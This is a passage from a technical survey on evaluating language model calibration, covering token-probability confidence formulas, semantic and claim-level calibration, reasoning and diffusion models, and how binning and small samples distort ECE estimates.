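The product of the token probabilities falls with every token, and whether that is a fault depends on what counts as a correct output. Suppose each token of a program is right 99% of the time, independently, and one wrong token breaks the program. A program of 10 tokens then works 90% of the time and one of 100 tokens 37% of the time. The product gives these figures, while the geometric mean is 0.99 for both. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, argue that only the geometric mean keeps outputs of different lengths comparable. It does make the scores comparable, but here it gives the same score to two programs with very different chances of working.

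Free text is different because much of the probability that the output doesn't receive goes to other good wordings. Suppose a text has 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, and the model splits its probability evenly between them. The product of these probabilities is about one in a million, although nothing is wrong with the text. Their geometric mean is 0.5, which is less extreme but still too low, because the chance that a reader would accept the text is 1.

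Some evaluators multiply only the probabilities of the tokens that seem to matter for the answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this product depends on the number of selected tokens as well as their probabilities.

### Choosing the event first

No formula is right for every purpose, so the evaluator needs to start by choosing an event of interest, as Kuleshov and Liang do in *Calibrated Structured Prediction* (2015). In their example, a program reads the handwritten word "land" and reports a confidence of 0.8 for the whole word and 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for its letters. The letter confidences multiply to only 0.52, but both sets of numbers can be calibrated if letter errors tend to occur together in the same words.

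Letter errors in the paper's real handwriting data seem to have clustered within words. The program read 84% of letters and 45% of words correctly. The paper describes the words as eight letters long, so if the errors had been independent, the program would have read only 25% of words correctly.

Pooling different events can also hide errors. Kuleshov and Liang imagine a two-part output whose first part is right half the time and whose second part is always right. A confidence of 0.75 in each is perfectly calibrated when the two are pooled, but off by 25 percentage points for each part.

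One way to get calibrated confidences is to collect a few features of each event and train a small classifier on held-out data to predict whether the event occurs. The features need not be probabilities. For whole handwritten words, the word's length and whether it was in a dictionary were alone enough to cut the squared error of the confidences by four fifths.

Slossberg, Anschel and colleagues (2020), in *On Calibration of Scene-Text Recognition Models*, took the same approach to eight neural networks that read words in photographs, such as those on street signs. They counted an output as correct only if the whole word was right, and used the product of the character probabilities as the confidence. The networks were overconfident, with an average word-level ECE of 5.98 points. They then chose one temperature per network to minimize word-level ECE, and the average on separate test data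 fell to 1.75 points.

Choosing the temperature to calibrate single characters instead of whole words left the attention-based networks worse calibrated than they were with no correction. These networks feed each predicted character back in before predicting the next. The networks without this feedback still improved, but less than with whole-word calibration. One would expect these results if characters in the same word tend to be right or wrong together.

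Fitting the temperature by log loss, the usual method, barely helped (5.88 points). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so fitting whole words by log loss gives the same temperature as fitting characters. Fitting by the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and label, lowered the average to 4.9. Fitting ECE directly did better partly because ECE was also the evaluation metric.

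Slossberg and colleagues also relaxed the event. Their edit-distance ECE keeps the formula but gives an output *ŷ* the label

$$\text{label}_n=1 \text{ if } \mathrm{ED}(\hat y,y)\le n,\text{ otherwise } 0$$

where ED is the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference *y*. With *n* = 0 this is ordinary exact match. Each *n* gets its own temperature and so its own confidence. If a network reads "COFFEE" as "COFEEE", it might report a 75% chance that the word is exactly right and a 98% chance that it is within one edit. A program could then search for similar words instead of discarding the reading.

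| Event | Average ECE before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 5.98 | 1.75 |
| At most one edit away | 2.8 | 1.31 |
| At most two edits away | 6.16 | 1.18 |

The middle column falls and then rises because the label becomes more lenient while the confidences stay the same. Accuracy in each bin can only go up, so the rise from 2.8 to 6.16 must come from underconfidence. The networks' confidences were higher than the share of words that were exactly right, but lower than the share that were nearly right. A fixed *n* is also much more lenient for short words, since one edit turns "cat" into "car" and two can turn it into "cup".

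### Programs and database queries

Programs suit this kind of test because one wrong token can make the whole program wrong and an evaluator can run them. In *Calibrated Interpretation* (2023), Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme studied models that turn plain English requests into programs. On SMCalFlow, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, they counted a program as correct if it matched the reference exactly, and compared the minimum and the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities as confidence scores for the whole program.

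| Model | ECE with the minimum | ECE with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 6.23 | 16.85 |
| T5-large | 8.29 | 18.01 |
| MISO | 5.57 | 5.49 |

BART-large and T5-large were badly overconfident when confidence was the mean token probability. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme explain that brackets and fixed keywords are easy to predict, so these tokens keep the mean high even when the model is unsure about one choice. MISO predicts the program's underlying graph instead of its written form, so it has less punctuation to raise the mean. This may be why the two methods agree for MISO.

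They also tested models on Spider, a set of questions to be answered with SQL, the standard database query language. Exact match is harsh here because a query that asks for x > 0 AND x < 5 fails if the reference has the two conditions in the other order. They therefore also judged the queries of one model, T5-base, by running them. Running a query once can be too lenient, because if the right answer is an empty table, every query that returns nothing passes, so they ran each query on a suite of test databases. The model was still overconfident at every level, but clearly less so than under exact match.

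Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme did not try the product. Ramachandran and Sarawagi (2024), in *Text-to-SQL Calibration*, did, on Spider and on BIRD, a harder set. They first rescaled every score by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from score to accuracy on held-out data. A raw product of 0.2 can become a confidence of 0.7 if queries with that score are usually right. Rescaling corrects the general level of a score but keeps its order, so a score that ranks wrong queries above right ones stays bad. These are the results with token probabilities from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

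| Score | ECE, Spider | Right query ranked above wrong one, Spider | ECE, BIRD | Right query ranked above wrong one, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 10.2 | 78.5% | 8.3 | 74.6% |
| Minimum | 12.0 | 68.9% | 7.3 | 66.7% |
| Geometric mean | 13.2 | 62.0% | 6.4 | 69.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 13.5 | 62.0% | 6.7 | 71.7% |

Of the four, the product ranks queries best on both sets, probably because long queries have more chances for error and the two means don't reflect that. But it also has the highest ECE of the four on BIRD, so Ramachandran and Sarawagi's conclusion that it gives the best calibration holds only for Spider. The experiment is also weak evidence about a model's confidence in its own output, since most of the token probabilities came from models that had not written the queries.

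Later work on code also uses measures other than the product of token probabilities. *Functional Entropy* (2026) includes the geometric mean and the minimum among its confidence scores. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) extends Platt scaling to include how often the parts of a query recur when the model answers repeatedly.

### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

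Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so an evaluator also has to decide which tokens to include. The final answer seems the natural choice because only the answer is marked right or wrong. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that it works badly. They tested five open models on three sets of school mathematics problems, and the arithmetic mean over the whole output had a lower ECE than the mean over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were:

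| Problem set | Accuracy | ECE, mean over all tokens | ECE, geometric mean over all tokens | ECE, mean over answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 5.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| SVAMP | 82.7% | 5.7 | 17.0 | 16.9 |
| GSMHard | 35.0% | 45.7 | 32.0 | 62.2 |

The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so the answer tokens are nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. For another model, Qwen3-8B, the ECE over answer tokens equals the error rate on all three sets (4.2, 2.8 and 19.0 points), as it would for a system that always reported a confidence of 1.

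Ma and colleagues attribute the better result for whole outputs to small differences in probability that add up along the reasoning. They found that average probabilities tend to rise over the course of right solutions and fall over wrong ones. But this doesn't explain why average confidence should match accuracy, and on GSMHard it doesn't match. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so Llama's average confidence on GSM8K must have been between 0.77 and 0.88. If nearly all the error on GSMHard was overconfidence, average confidence there was about 0.81, so it hardly changed while accuracy fell by 47 percentage points. The low ECE on GSM8K therefore looks largely like a coincidence between the model's typical token probability and its accuracy on that set.

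Rescaling can correct the overall level of confidence, often with as few as 50 labeled examples, but a correction fitted on one set of problems may not work on another. When Ma and colleagues rescaled Llama's answer-token confidences, a curve fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 20.9 points, but one fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 18.9 points.

### Models that do not write from left to right

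Masked diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order and often several at a time. The left-to-right factorisation assumed so far doesn't apply to them, and the probability of a token depends on the step at which it is measured.

Suppose such a model has two blanks to fill with the name of a city, and considers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely. It produces "New York".

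| How the probabilities arise | "New" | "York" | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fills one blank, then the other | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| The model fills both blanks in one step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The evaluator checks each word with the other visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row gives the model's actual probability of the text. The second treats the words as independent, and a model that fills both blanks at once could also produce "New Angeles". In the third, each word raises the other's probability, even if the right answer was Chicago.

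Yadav and colleagues used the third method, taking the geometric mean of the highest probability at each position of the finished text. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B had an average confidence of 0.999 but was right 18.5% of the time, for an ECE of 81.4 points. LLaMA-3-8B, a left-to-right model of the same size, had an ECE of 29.2 points.

The method of computing confidence explains only a little of that overconfidence. LLaDA's ECE, averaged over three sets of questions, was 43.3 points. It fell to 39.0 with the probabilities of the tokens actually written and to 38.5 with the probabilities from the moment the model filled each blank. Both are still about twice LLaMA-3's 18.7. One reason is that these models fill a blank when its leading candidate becomes probable, so the procedure itself favors high confidence.

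The choice of formula affected ECE more than the timing did. Using the minimum token probability instead of the geometric mean raised LLaMA-3's ECE to 56.7 points, mostly from underconfidence, and lowered LLaDA's to 36.0, so LLaDA went from the worse calibrated of the two models to the better. Yadav and colleagues dismiss the minimum as degenerate because a single token decides the score, but that property was an advantage for the SMCalFlow programs.

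Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, record each token's probability when the model fills the blank and take the geometric mean, once over everything the model wrote and once over the final answer. With the usual rule, which fills every blank whose top candidate passes a threshold, the diffusion model Dream-7B gave these results:

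| Task | Accuracy | ECE, all tokens | ECE, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2% | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 42.4% | 45.5 | 50.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9% | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 18.9% | 66.5 | 61.5 |

Including the reasoning helps in mathematics, as it did for Ma and colleagues, but makes almost no difference in programming and hurts on the puzzles. Jiang and Park add that a low ECE over all tokens would not mean every sentence of the reasoning is right, because the label refers only to the final result.

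Their own method averages the predictions of several slightly altered copies of the model and fills the blanks where the average is most certain. In its best-calibrated setting, it lowered the ECE over all tokens from 66.5 to 25.7 points on Countdown and from 10.0 to 6.5 on GSM8K. Most of the GSM8K gain didn't require the altered copies, since filling the blanks in order of the original model's certainty already lowered the ECE to 7.1. On Countdown, accuracy rose by only 8.9 percentage points, so if the error was all overconfidence, average confidence must have fallen by about 32. The method also changes what the model writes, so the ECE before and after is measured on different outputs as well as different confidences.

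## Calibration over meanings and claims

All the formulas built from token probabilities measure confidence in one exact wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" get separate scores even though they give the same answer to a question about the capital of France. An evaluator can instead estimate the model's confidence in a meaning by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer comes back, whatever its wording.

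1. Sample several answers to each question, normally at temperature 1, so that each answer turns up about as often as the model's own probabilities imply.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one meaning class.
3. Take the largest class as the model's answer, and its share of the samples as the confidence.
4. Label that class 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Apply the ECE formula to the confidences and labels from all questions.

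If eight of ten samples mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", the answer is Paris and the confidence is 0.8. This share estimates the total probability of all wordings that mean "Paris", so confidence isn't lowered when that probability is split among synonyms. The method also works on commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available, but it requires sampling many answers to every question.

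The share measures how consistent the model's answers are. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a confidence of 1, and ECE counts the full 100 points of overconfidence on that question.

### Grouping the answers

For mathematics problems, a short program can group the answers by extracting the final numbers and comparing them. For other questions, evaluators usually use a second language model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses Qwen3-14B to reduce each full-sentence answer to a short one and then judge whether two short answers mean the same thing, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" are grouped together. This is a variation on the test used for semantic entropy, an earlier measure of uncertainty over meanings. That test groups two answers together if each implies the other.

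Grouping errors change the confidence. If ten samples contain "Seattle" three times, "Seattle, WA" three times and "Tacoma" four times, correct grouping gives Seattle with confidence 0.6. If the grouping model keeps the two spellings apart, the answer becomes Tacoma with confidence 0.4, so both the confidence and the label may be wrong. Merging answers that differ in meaning inflates the confidence.

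Some cases have no correct grouping. A lenient judge may accept "the early 1910s" as equivalent to both "1912" and "1913", but not accept the two years as equivalent to each other. The classes then depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. The grader also has to be exactly as strict as the grouping. If one class holds both "1912" and "1913", its label depends on which of the two the grader checks.

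### The error that sampling adds

Even with perfect grouping, sampling can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives two answers to a question with probability 0.5 each, and each is right half the time. The model is calibrated, but ten samples rarely split evenly, and step 3 always picks the more frequent answer. That answer's share of the samples averages 62%, but it is right only 50% of the time, so the model looks 12 points overconfident. If ten answers were equally likely, the largest share among ten samples would average 27%, although each answer's true probability is 10%.

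When the probabilities are unequal, there is a second effect, because the less likely answer sometimes appears more often in the samples. With true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and ten samples, the less likely answer is chosen about 27% of the time (breaking ties at random). The chosen answer is then right 54.7% of the time, although it makes up 64.7% of the samples on average. The next table shows, in percentage points, how overconfident a calibrated model appears when there are two possible answers.

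| Samples per question | True probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

For an even split, the error is about 0.40/√*n*, where *n* is the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. When one answer clearly leads, the error approaches zero much faster as *n* grows. The error is therefore largest on test sets with many hard questions.

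Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, analyzed this error and gave the measure its name, semantic ECE or Sem-ECE. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who proposed inference ECE.) The ingredients are older. Researchers had used the share of the most common answer as a confidence since at least 2023, and the Apple researchers behind *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* had measured calibration with meaning classes in November 2025. The May 2026 paper added two explicit versions of the confidence. Write *z<sub>i</sub>* for the meaning class of the *i*-th sample. The first version is the procedure above:

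$$\hat c_1=\max_k \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[z_i=k]$$

The second chooses the answer *ẑ* in the same way, then measures its share in *m* fresh samples *z′<sub>j</sub>*:

$$\hat c_2=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[z'_j=\hat z]$$

Sem-ECE is the usual ten-bin ECE, computed by comparing either of the two confidences with the label of the chosen class. The fresh samples weren't used to choose the answer, so the share of them that match it equals, on average, the model's probability of that answer. In the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, this share averages 54.7%, the same as the accuracy. It is below 0.6, the probability of the model's most likely answer, because the samples used to choose an answer sometimes select the less likely one.

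Wang and colleagues prove that both versions approach the true value as the number of samples grows, and that the second, which uses fresh samples, gives the lower calibration error on questions where the top two answers are close. The proof of that comparison assumes enough samples for the estimated share to fall almost always in the same bin as the true share, and ten are far too few. If every question in a test set were an even split, the share among ten fresh samples would scatter on both sides of 50%, while accuracy would be 50% in every bin. The average confidence would be right because fresh samples remove the one-sided bias, but the scatter, which only more samples can remove, would still produce an ECE of 12.3 points, the same as with the first version.

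In tests on five commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the second version had a lower calibration error than the models' stated confidence for most combinations of model and question set. This is a reason to prefer it as a confidence signal, but it does not by itself show that Sem-ECE measures calibration more accurately, since a poor estimate can also produce a lower figure.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* used Sem-ECE in August 2026 to test a training method on free-form answers. Four of its five authors also worked on the Sem-ECE paper, so this does not yet show wide uptake.

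### Why pretraining can calibrate meanings

Language models are trained to predict tokens, not meanings, so there is no obvious reason for their confidence in meanings to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes and tests an explanation for how it could be. The five steps use the paper's definition of semantic calibration. For example, among questions where a calibrated model's most probable meaning class has probability 0.7, that class is right 70% of the time. The definition works for any rule that sorts answers into classes, and a model may be calibrated under one rule but not another.

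The explanation starts from what miscalibration would cost the model in training. Imagine that a model's top class has probability 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. One could improve the model by shrinking the probability of every wording in that class by the same factor and rescaling the rest:

$$p'(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}p(y\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top class}\\ p(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

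Here *c* is the model's confidence in its top class, and *τ* is any function that sets the size of the correction for each confidence. Lowering 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the average log loss on these questions by about 0.02. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes if and only if no correction of this kind reduces its loss.

The second step is the assumption that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which has partial theoretical support. The third step concerns which corrections are easy. A model writes token by token, so to make "a Paris-type answer" less likely, it has to adjust its first token, before it has settled on a wording. It can do that only if it can already predict how likely its answer is to be Paris. The paper proves that if the model can predict this at every point in the answer, a small addition to the model would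 be enough to make the correction, but not that training produces such an addition.

Three predictions follow from this account. Pretrained models should be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning or preference training can break this calibration because it no longer minimizes log loss. Reasoning before the answer can also break it, because on a hard problem the model can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach.

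The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematical questions, GSM8K (school problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the researchers drew 50 samples per question, for up to 10,000 questions per set. They measured calibration error with smooth ECE, which does not use bins.

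Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, on both mathematics and trivia. Calibration was no worse when they answered in a full sentence than in a single word, which is consistent with the idea that phrasing doesn't matter. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, though much less accurate. When a model is evenly split between two answers, estimating its confidence from 50 samples makes it look 5.6 points more overconfident, so calibration on close questions may have been slightly better than measured.

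A further experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers added a small trainable component to Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and trained it to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed over the classes, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Where the component learned the task well, the original model was well calibrated. The component did badly on answers with reasoning and on full-sentence answers from the smallest model, and calibration error was also high in those cases. The experiment covered only fifteen combinations of model size and answer style, but its results could easily have contradicted the theory.

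The paper states several limits. It covers only confidence measured by sampling, not confidence stated in the generated text. Sampling 50 answers per question takes too much compute for many uses. The evidence comes from only four question sets. The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so it gives no reason to expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, where a model that has learned what people write will repeat their mistakes with high confidence. Two of the three steps of the argument lack a full proof.

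### What instruction tuning and reasoning change

Many of the instruction-tuned models in the same experiments were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In the Mistral comparison described earlier, most of the miscalibration came from preference optimization.

Reasoning often had the opposite effect. Pretrained models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the samples. If 60% of the samples for each problem reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer is nearly always right, but its confidence is only 0.6. A method that picks the most common of many answers can therefore be accurate but badly calibrated. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the competition problems.

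The broadest comparison of token-level confidence is *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (February 2026), a benchmark of scientific question answering. Müller, Popovič and colleagues first had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and took the letter's probability as the confidence. In most model families, though not Mistral's, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter, whether or not it was right. Calibration error was larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on recall questions.

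Among models trained to reason, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral produced reasoning that fixed on one option early, and their probabilities collapsed in the same way. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, and their final probabilities stayed spread out and at least roughly as well calibrated as those of the pretrained versions. This difference is more closely associated with the developer than with model size, so training methods are the likely cause, but the developers don't disclose enough to test this.

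A second experiment compared four confidence signals on the same 685,000 long answers from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. For multiple-choice questions, the models reasoned about each option separately, then judged it right or wrong.

| Signal | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | Multiplies token confidences, after allowing for synonyms | Near 0 for all long answers |
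| P(True) | Asks the model if its answer is true and takes the probability of "true" | Mostly near 1, right or wrong |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a probability | A few high values, little relation to accuracy |
| Answer consistency | Share of ten samples that reach the same conclusion | Rises with accuracy |

Agreement between samples was clearly more informative than the other three, but it is less certain that it was well calibrated, because the main summary of the results is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be perfect even when every confidence is too low. For example, a model with accuracies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 at confidences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 but is underconfident by 40 percentage points in every bin.

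This matters because the two papers seem to conflict. Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of semantic calibration from short answers to long reasoning, but the 2025 experiments had already included reasoning, on GSM8K among other sets, and found poor calibration there. Both results can be true, because underconfidence of the kind seen in 2025 would leave the correlation high. The benchmark supports using agreement to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones, but gives weaker support for reading a share of 0.7 as a 70% chance of being right. The benchmark paper also lists cases where agreement fails, such as errors that a model repeats in every sample and questions with more than one reasonable reading.

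### Long answers, item by item

A long answer can be right in one line and wrong in the next, so a single confidence score for the whole answer is of little use to someone who has to check it. Scoring confidence for each part requires labeling each part as correct or incorrect, which is difficult. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids human and model graders by using tasks with one computable answer. Its July 2026 benchmark, SALT, asks models to multiply matrices, trace programs, deduce truth values, write out the complement of a DNA sequence, or list all the words of some category in a passage. Every matrix entry, letter or word is an item with a known correct value. The six main tasks contain about 55,000 items, and the researchers tested more than 50 models.

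They then measured ECE at each relative position in the answer, using an item's mean token probability as its confidence. ECE rose steadily from about 20 points near the start to above 50 near the end. Models also got more items wrong as they went on, so ECE probably rose because accuracy fell while the token probabilities stayed high.

The trend reversed when the researchers corrected each confidence by replacing it with the accuracy of similar confidences on held-out data. ECE was then high at the start and dropped quickly. One probable cause is that the correction was fitted to all positions together, so it lowers every confidence to suit the many later errors and makes the early items look underconfident. A single ECE for the whole answer would show neither pattern.

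Part of the rise may come from the labels. SALT compares items by position, so the fifth item written is checked against the fifth item of the correct answer. If the correct sequence is A C G T A C and the model skips the first C, it writes A G T A C, and only the first letter counts as right although the model made one mistake. An early slip can thus make all later items count as errors, and the chance that a slip has occurred grows with length. Amit and colleagues found that a more flexible alignment changed the results for some tasks, but they regard strict positions as more realistic. That is reasonable for a matrix, where a shifted entry is a wrong entry, but in the DNA task it marks more items wrong than most readers would.

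SALT compared otherwise identical models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of correct items by 78% and lowered ECE by 61% in relative terms, but confidence scores distinguished correct items from incorrect ones less well. The researchers' statistical analysis attributed the whole improvement in ECE to higher accuracy, which is enough to lower ECE when a model's confidences are near 1.

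### Splitting free text into claims

Ordinary prose has no fixed items, so an evaluator has to create them. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini break each answer into claims of at most 15 words that make sense on their own, typically three to six per answer. The confidence in a claim *c* is a weighted average of two signals:

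$$\text{conf}(c)=\alpha\,\text{freq}(c)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{ver}(c)$$

Here freq(*c*) is the share of sampled answers that contain the claim, and ver(*c*) comes from checking the claim itself, using a stated confidence or, for open models, its token probabilities. The researchers chose the weight *α* for each model on held-out data where they could, and they also rescaled the claim confidences.

The table compares this method's ECE, in percentage points, with the ECE of a single confidence score for the whole answer, before and after temperature scaling.

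| Model | TriviaQA, whole answer | After scaling | Claims | TruthfulQA, whole answer | After scaling | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 4.5 | 20.0 | 38.6 | 15.4 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4 | 4.2 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 5.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 18.7 | 6.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 27.7 | 11.8 | 41.2 |

Abbasli and colleagues' figures show that on TriviaQA their claim method gives a much lower ECE than the uncorrected confidence only for Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, although they write that it does so for every model. For Llama and Mistral the method is clearly worse, and plain temperature scaling beats it in seven of the eight comparisons. On TruthfulQA it fails for all four models, because a model that has learned a misconception repeats it in every sample and confirms it when asked. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception there, with an ECE of 6.6 points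 against 32.5 for its stated confidence in the whole answer.

These comparisons also measure the calibration of different events, since a whole answer can be wrong while most of its claims are right. The paper does not explain how it labeled individual claims, although TriviaQA supplies only one short answer per question. A lower ECE is therefore a much weaker argument for claim-level confidence than its usefulness to a reader who wants to know which sentence to check.

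Extracting claims can introduce errors. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and found that up to 12% of claims had problems, such as containing two assertions. Amit and colleagues point out that taking a claim out of its context also separates it from the probabilities with which the model generated it. For models that reason at length, Abbasli and colleagues advise extracting claims only from the final answer, because claims from the intermediate steps dilute the score.

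In long text, unlike in short answers, the frequency signal treats a sample that omits a claim the same as one that contradicts it. If three of ten sampled biographies mention a birthplace, the claim gets a frequency of 0.3 even if the other seven leave the birthplace out, so true but minor details look doubtful.

Claim-level ECE doesn't account for omissions. If advice on a medicine made four correct claims at high confidence but left out a dangerous interaction, its claim-level ECE would still be excellent. Measuring omissions requires a list of what a complete answer contains. SALT has such a list, so it can compute recall (the share of required items that the model supplied) as well as precision (the share of supplied items that are right). The two were almost perfectly correlated across its tasks, so SALT reports only precision. The correlation was weakest, at 0.92, for finding words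 in a passage, where the model has to determine how many items to list. There is less reason to expect recall and precision to agree in free text, where a cautious model can say very little.

As with tokens, the calibration of individual claims is a poor guide to the calibration of the whole answer, because errors in different claims may be correlated. If an answer has four claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.9, the chance that all four are right can be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Abbasli and colleagues leave confidence for interdependent claims to future work.

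Amit and colleagues measured one form of this dependence in the DNA task, where each letter can be worked out without the others. They changed earlier letters in a model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, then had the model write the next letter again. Errors anywhere in the earlier text made the next letter less likely to be right, and introducing errors lowered accuracy at least twice as much as fixing them raised it. In their fitted curves, the chance of a right letter after a flawless beginning also fell from 92% at the start to 23% in the longest answers, though the experiment did not vary length independently. Both results concern accuracy, but they suggest that once a reader finds one claim to be wrong, the stated confidence in the claims after it is probably too high.

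## How binning and small samples distort the estimate

ECE only estimates the true calibration error, even after an evaluator has settled the confidence, the correctness label and the unit to score. Binning can make the estimate too low because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel. A small test set can make it too high because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as miscalibration. Both effects usually occur together, and the size of each depends on the number of bins.

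### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a system makes half of its predictions at confidence 0.81 and gets 89% of them right, and makes the other half at 0.89 and gets 81% right. With ten equal-width bins, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0, although the confidence is off by 8 points at both levels. The two errors cancel because ECE averages within each bin before taking the absolute value.

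With unlimited data, cancellation is the only error left, so binned ECE can understate the true calibration error but never overstate it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves this for any set of bins and shows that splitting bins further can only bring the figure closer to the true error. It also shows that for any choice of bins, there is a possible system with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 49 points. The system's confidences are all close to 0.5, and within each bin the answers with lower confidence are always right and those with higher confidence are always wrong.

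In ordinary ECE, gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel only if the system is overconfident in one part of a bin and underconfident in another. If it is overconfident everywhere, ECE is correct even with a single bin. Cancellation is therefore a bigger concern after recalibration, because temperature scaling and Platt scaling bring the average gap close to 0 and can leave small gaps in both directions.

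Kumar and colleagues tested how the number of bins affects the estimate. They took a classifier that was right on 64.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, recalibrated it by Platt scaling on 20,000 images and measured its calibration on 25,000 others. The estimated error was about 2 points with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. These figures use squared gaps, and averaging within a bin can lower a squared-gap estimate even when all the gaps in the bin have the same sign. However, the estimate also rose with more bins when they used absolute gaps. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the results with absolute gaps were too noisy to show whether it rose.

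"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" concludes that systems whose confidence can take any value look better calibrated than they are, and that no finite number of bins shows by how much. It proposes replacing each confidence, after recalibration, with the average of its bin, so that the system reports only a limited set of values. In the example above, the system would report 0.85 every time and be right 85% of the time, which is perfect calibration, but the user could no longer tell the two groups apart.

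### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Now take a perfectly calibrated system and a bin of *n* predictions, all at confidence *p*. The number of right answers varies by chance, so the bin's accuracy scatters around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the scatter is roughly normal, its average distance from the center is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected gap is therefore

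$$\mathbb E\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}-\mathrm{conf}\bigr|\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

For ten predictions at 0.8, this gives 10.1 percentage points, and the exact binomial calculation gives 9.7. ECE uses the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel when averaged over the bins. The next table shows the approximate ECE, in percentage points, of a perfectly calibrated system whose confidences are all near 0.8 and fill the bins equally.

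| Answers in the test set | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The spurious error is proportional to the square root of the number of bins divided by the number of answers, so using four times as many answers halves it and using four times as many bins doubles it. This error is separate from the overconfidence that appears when an evaluator samples too few answers to each question.

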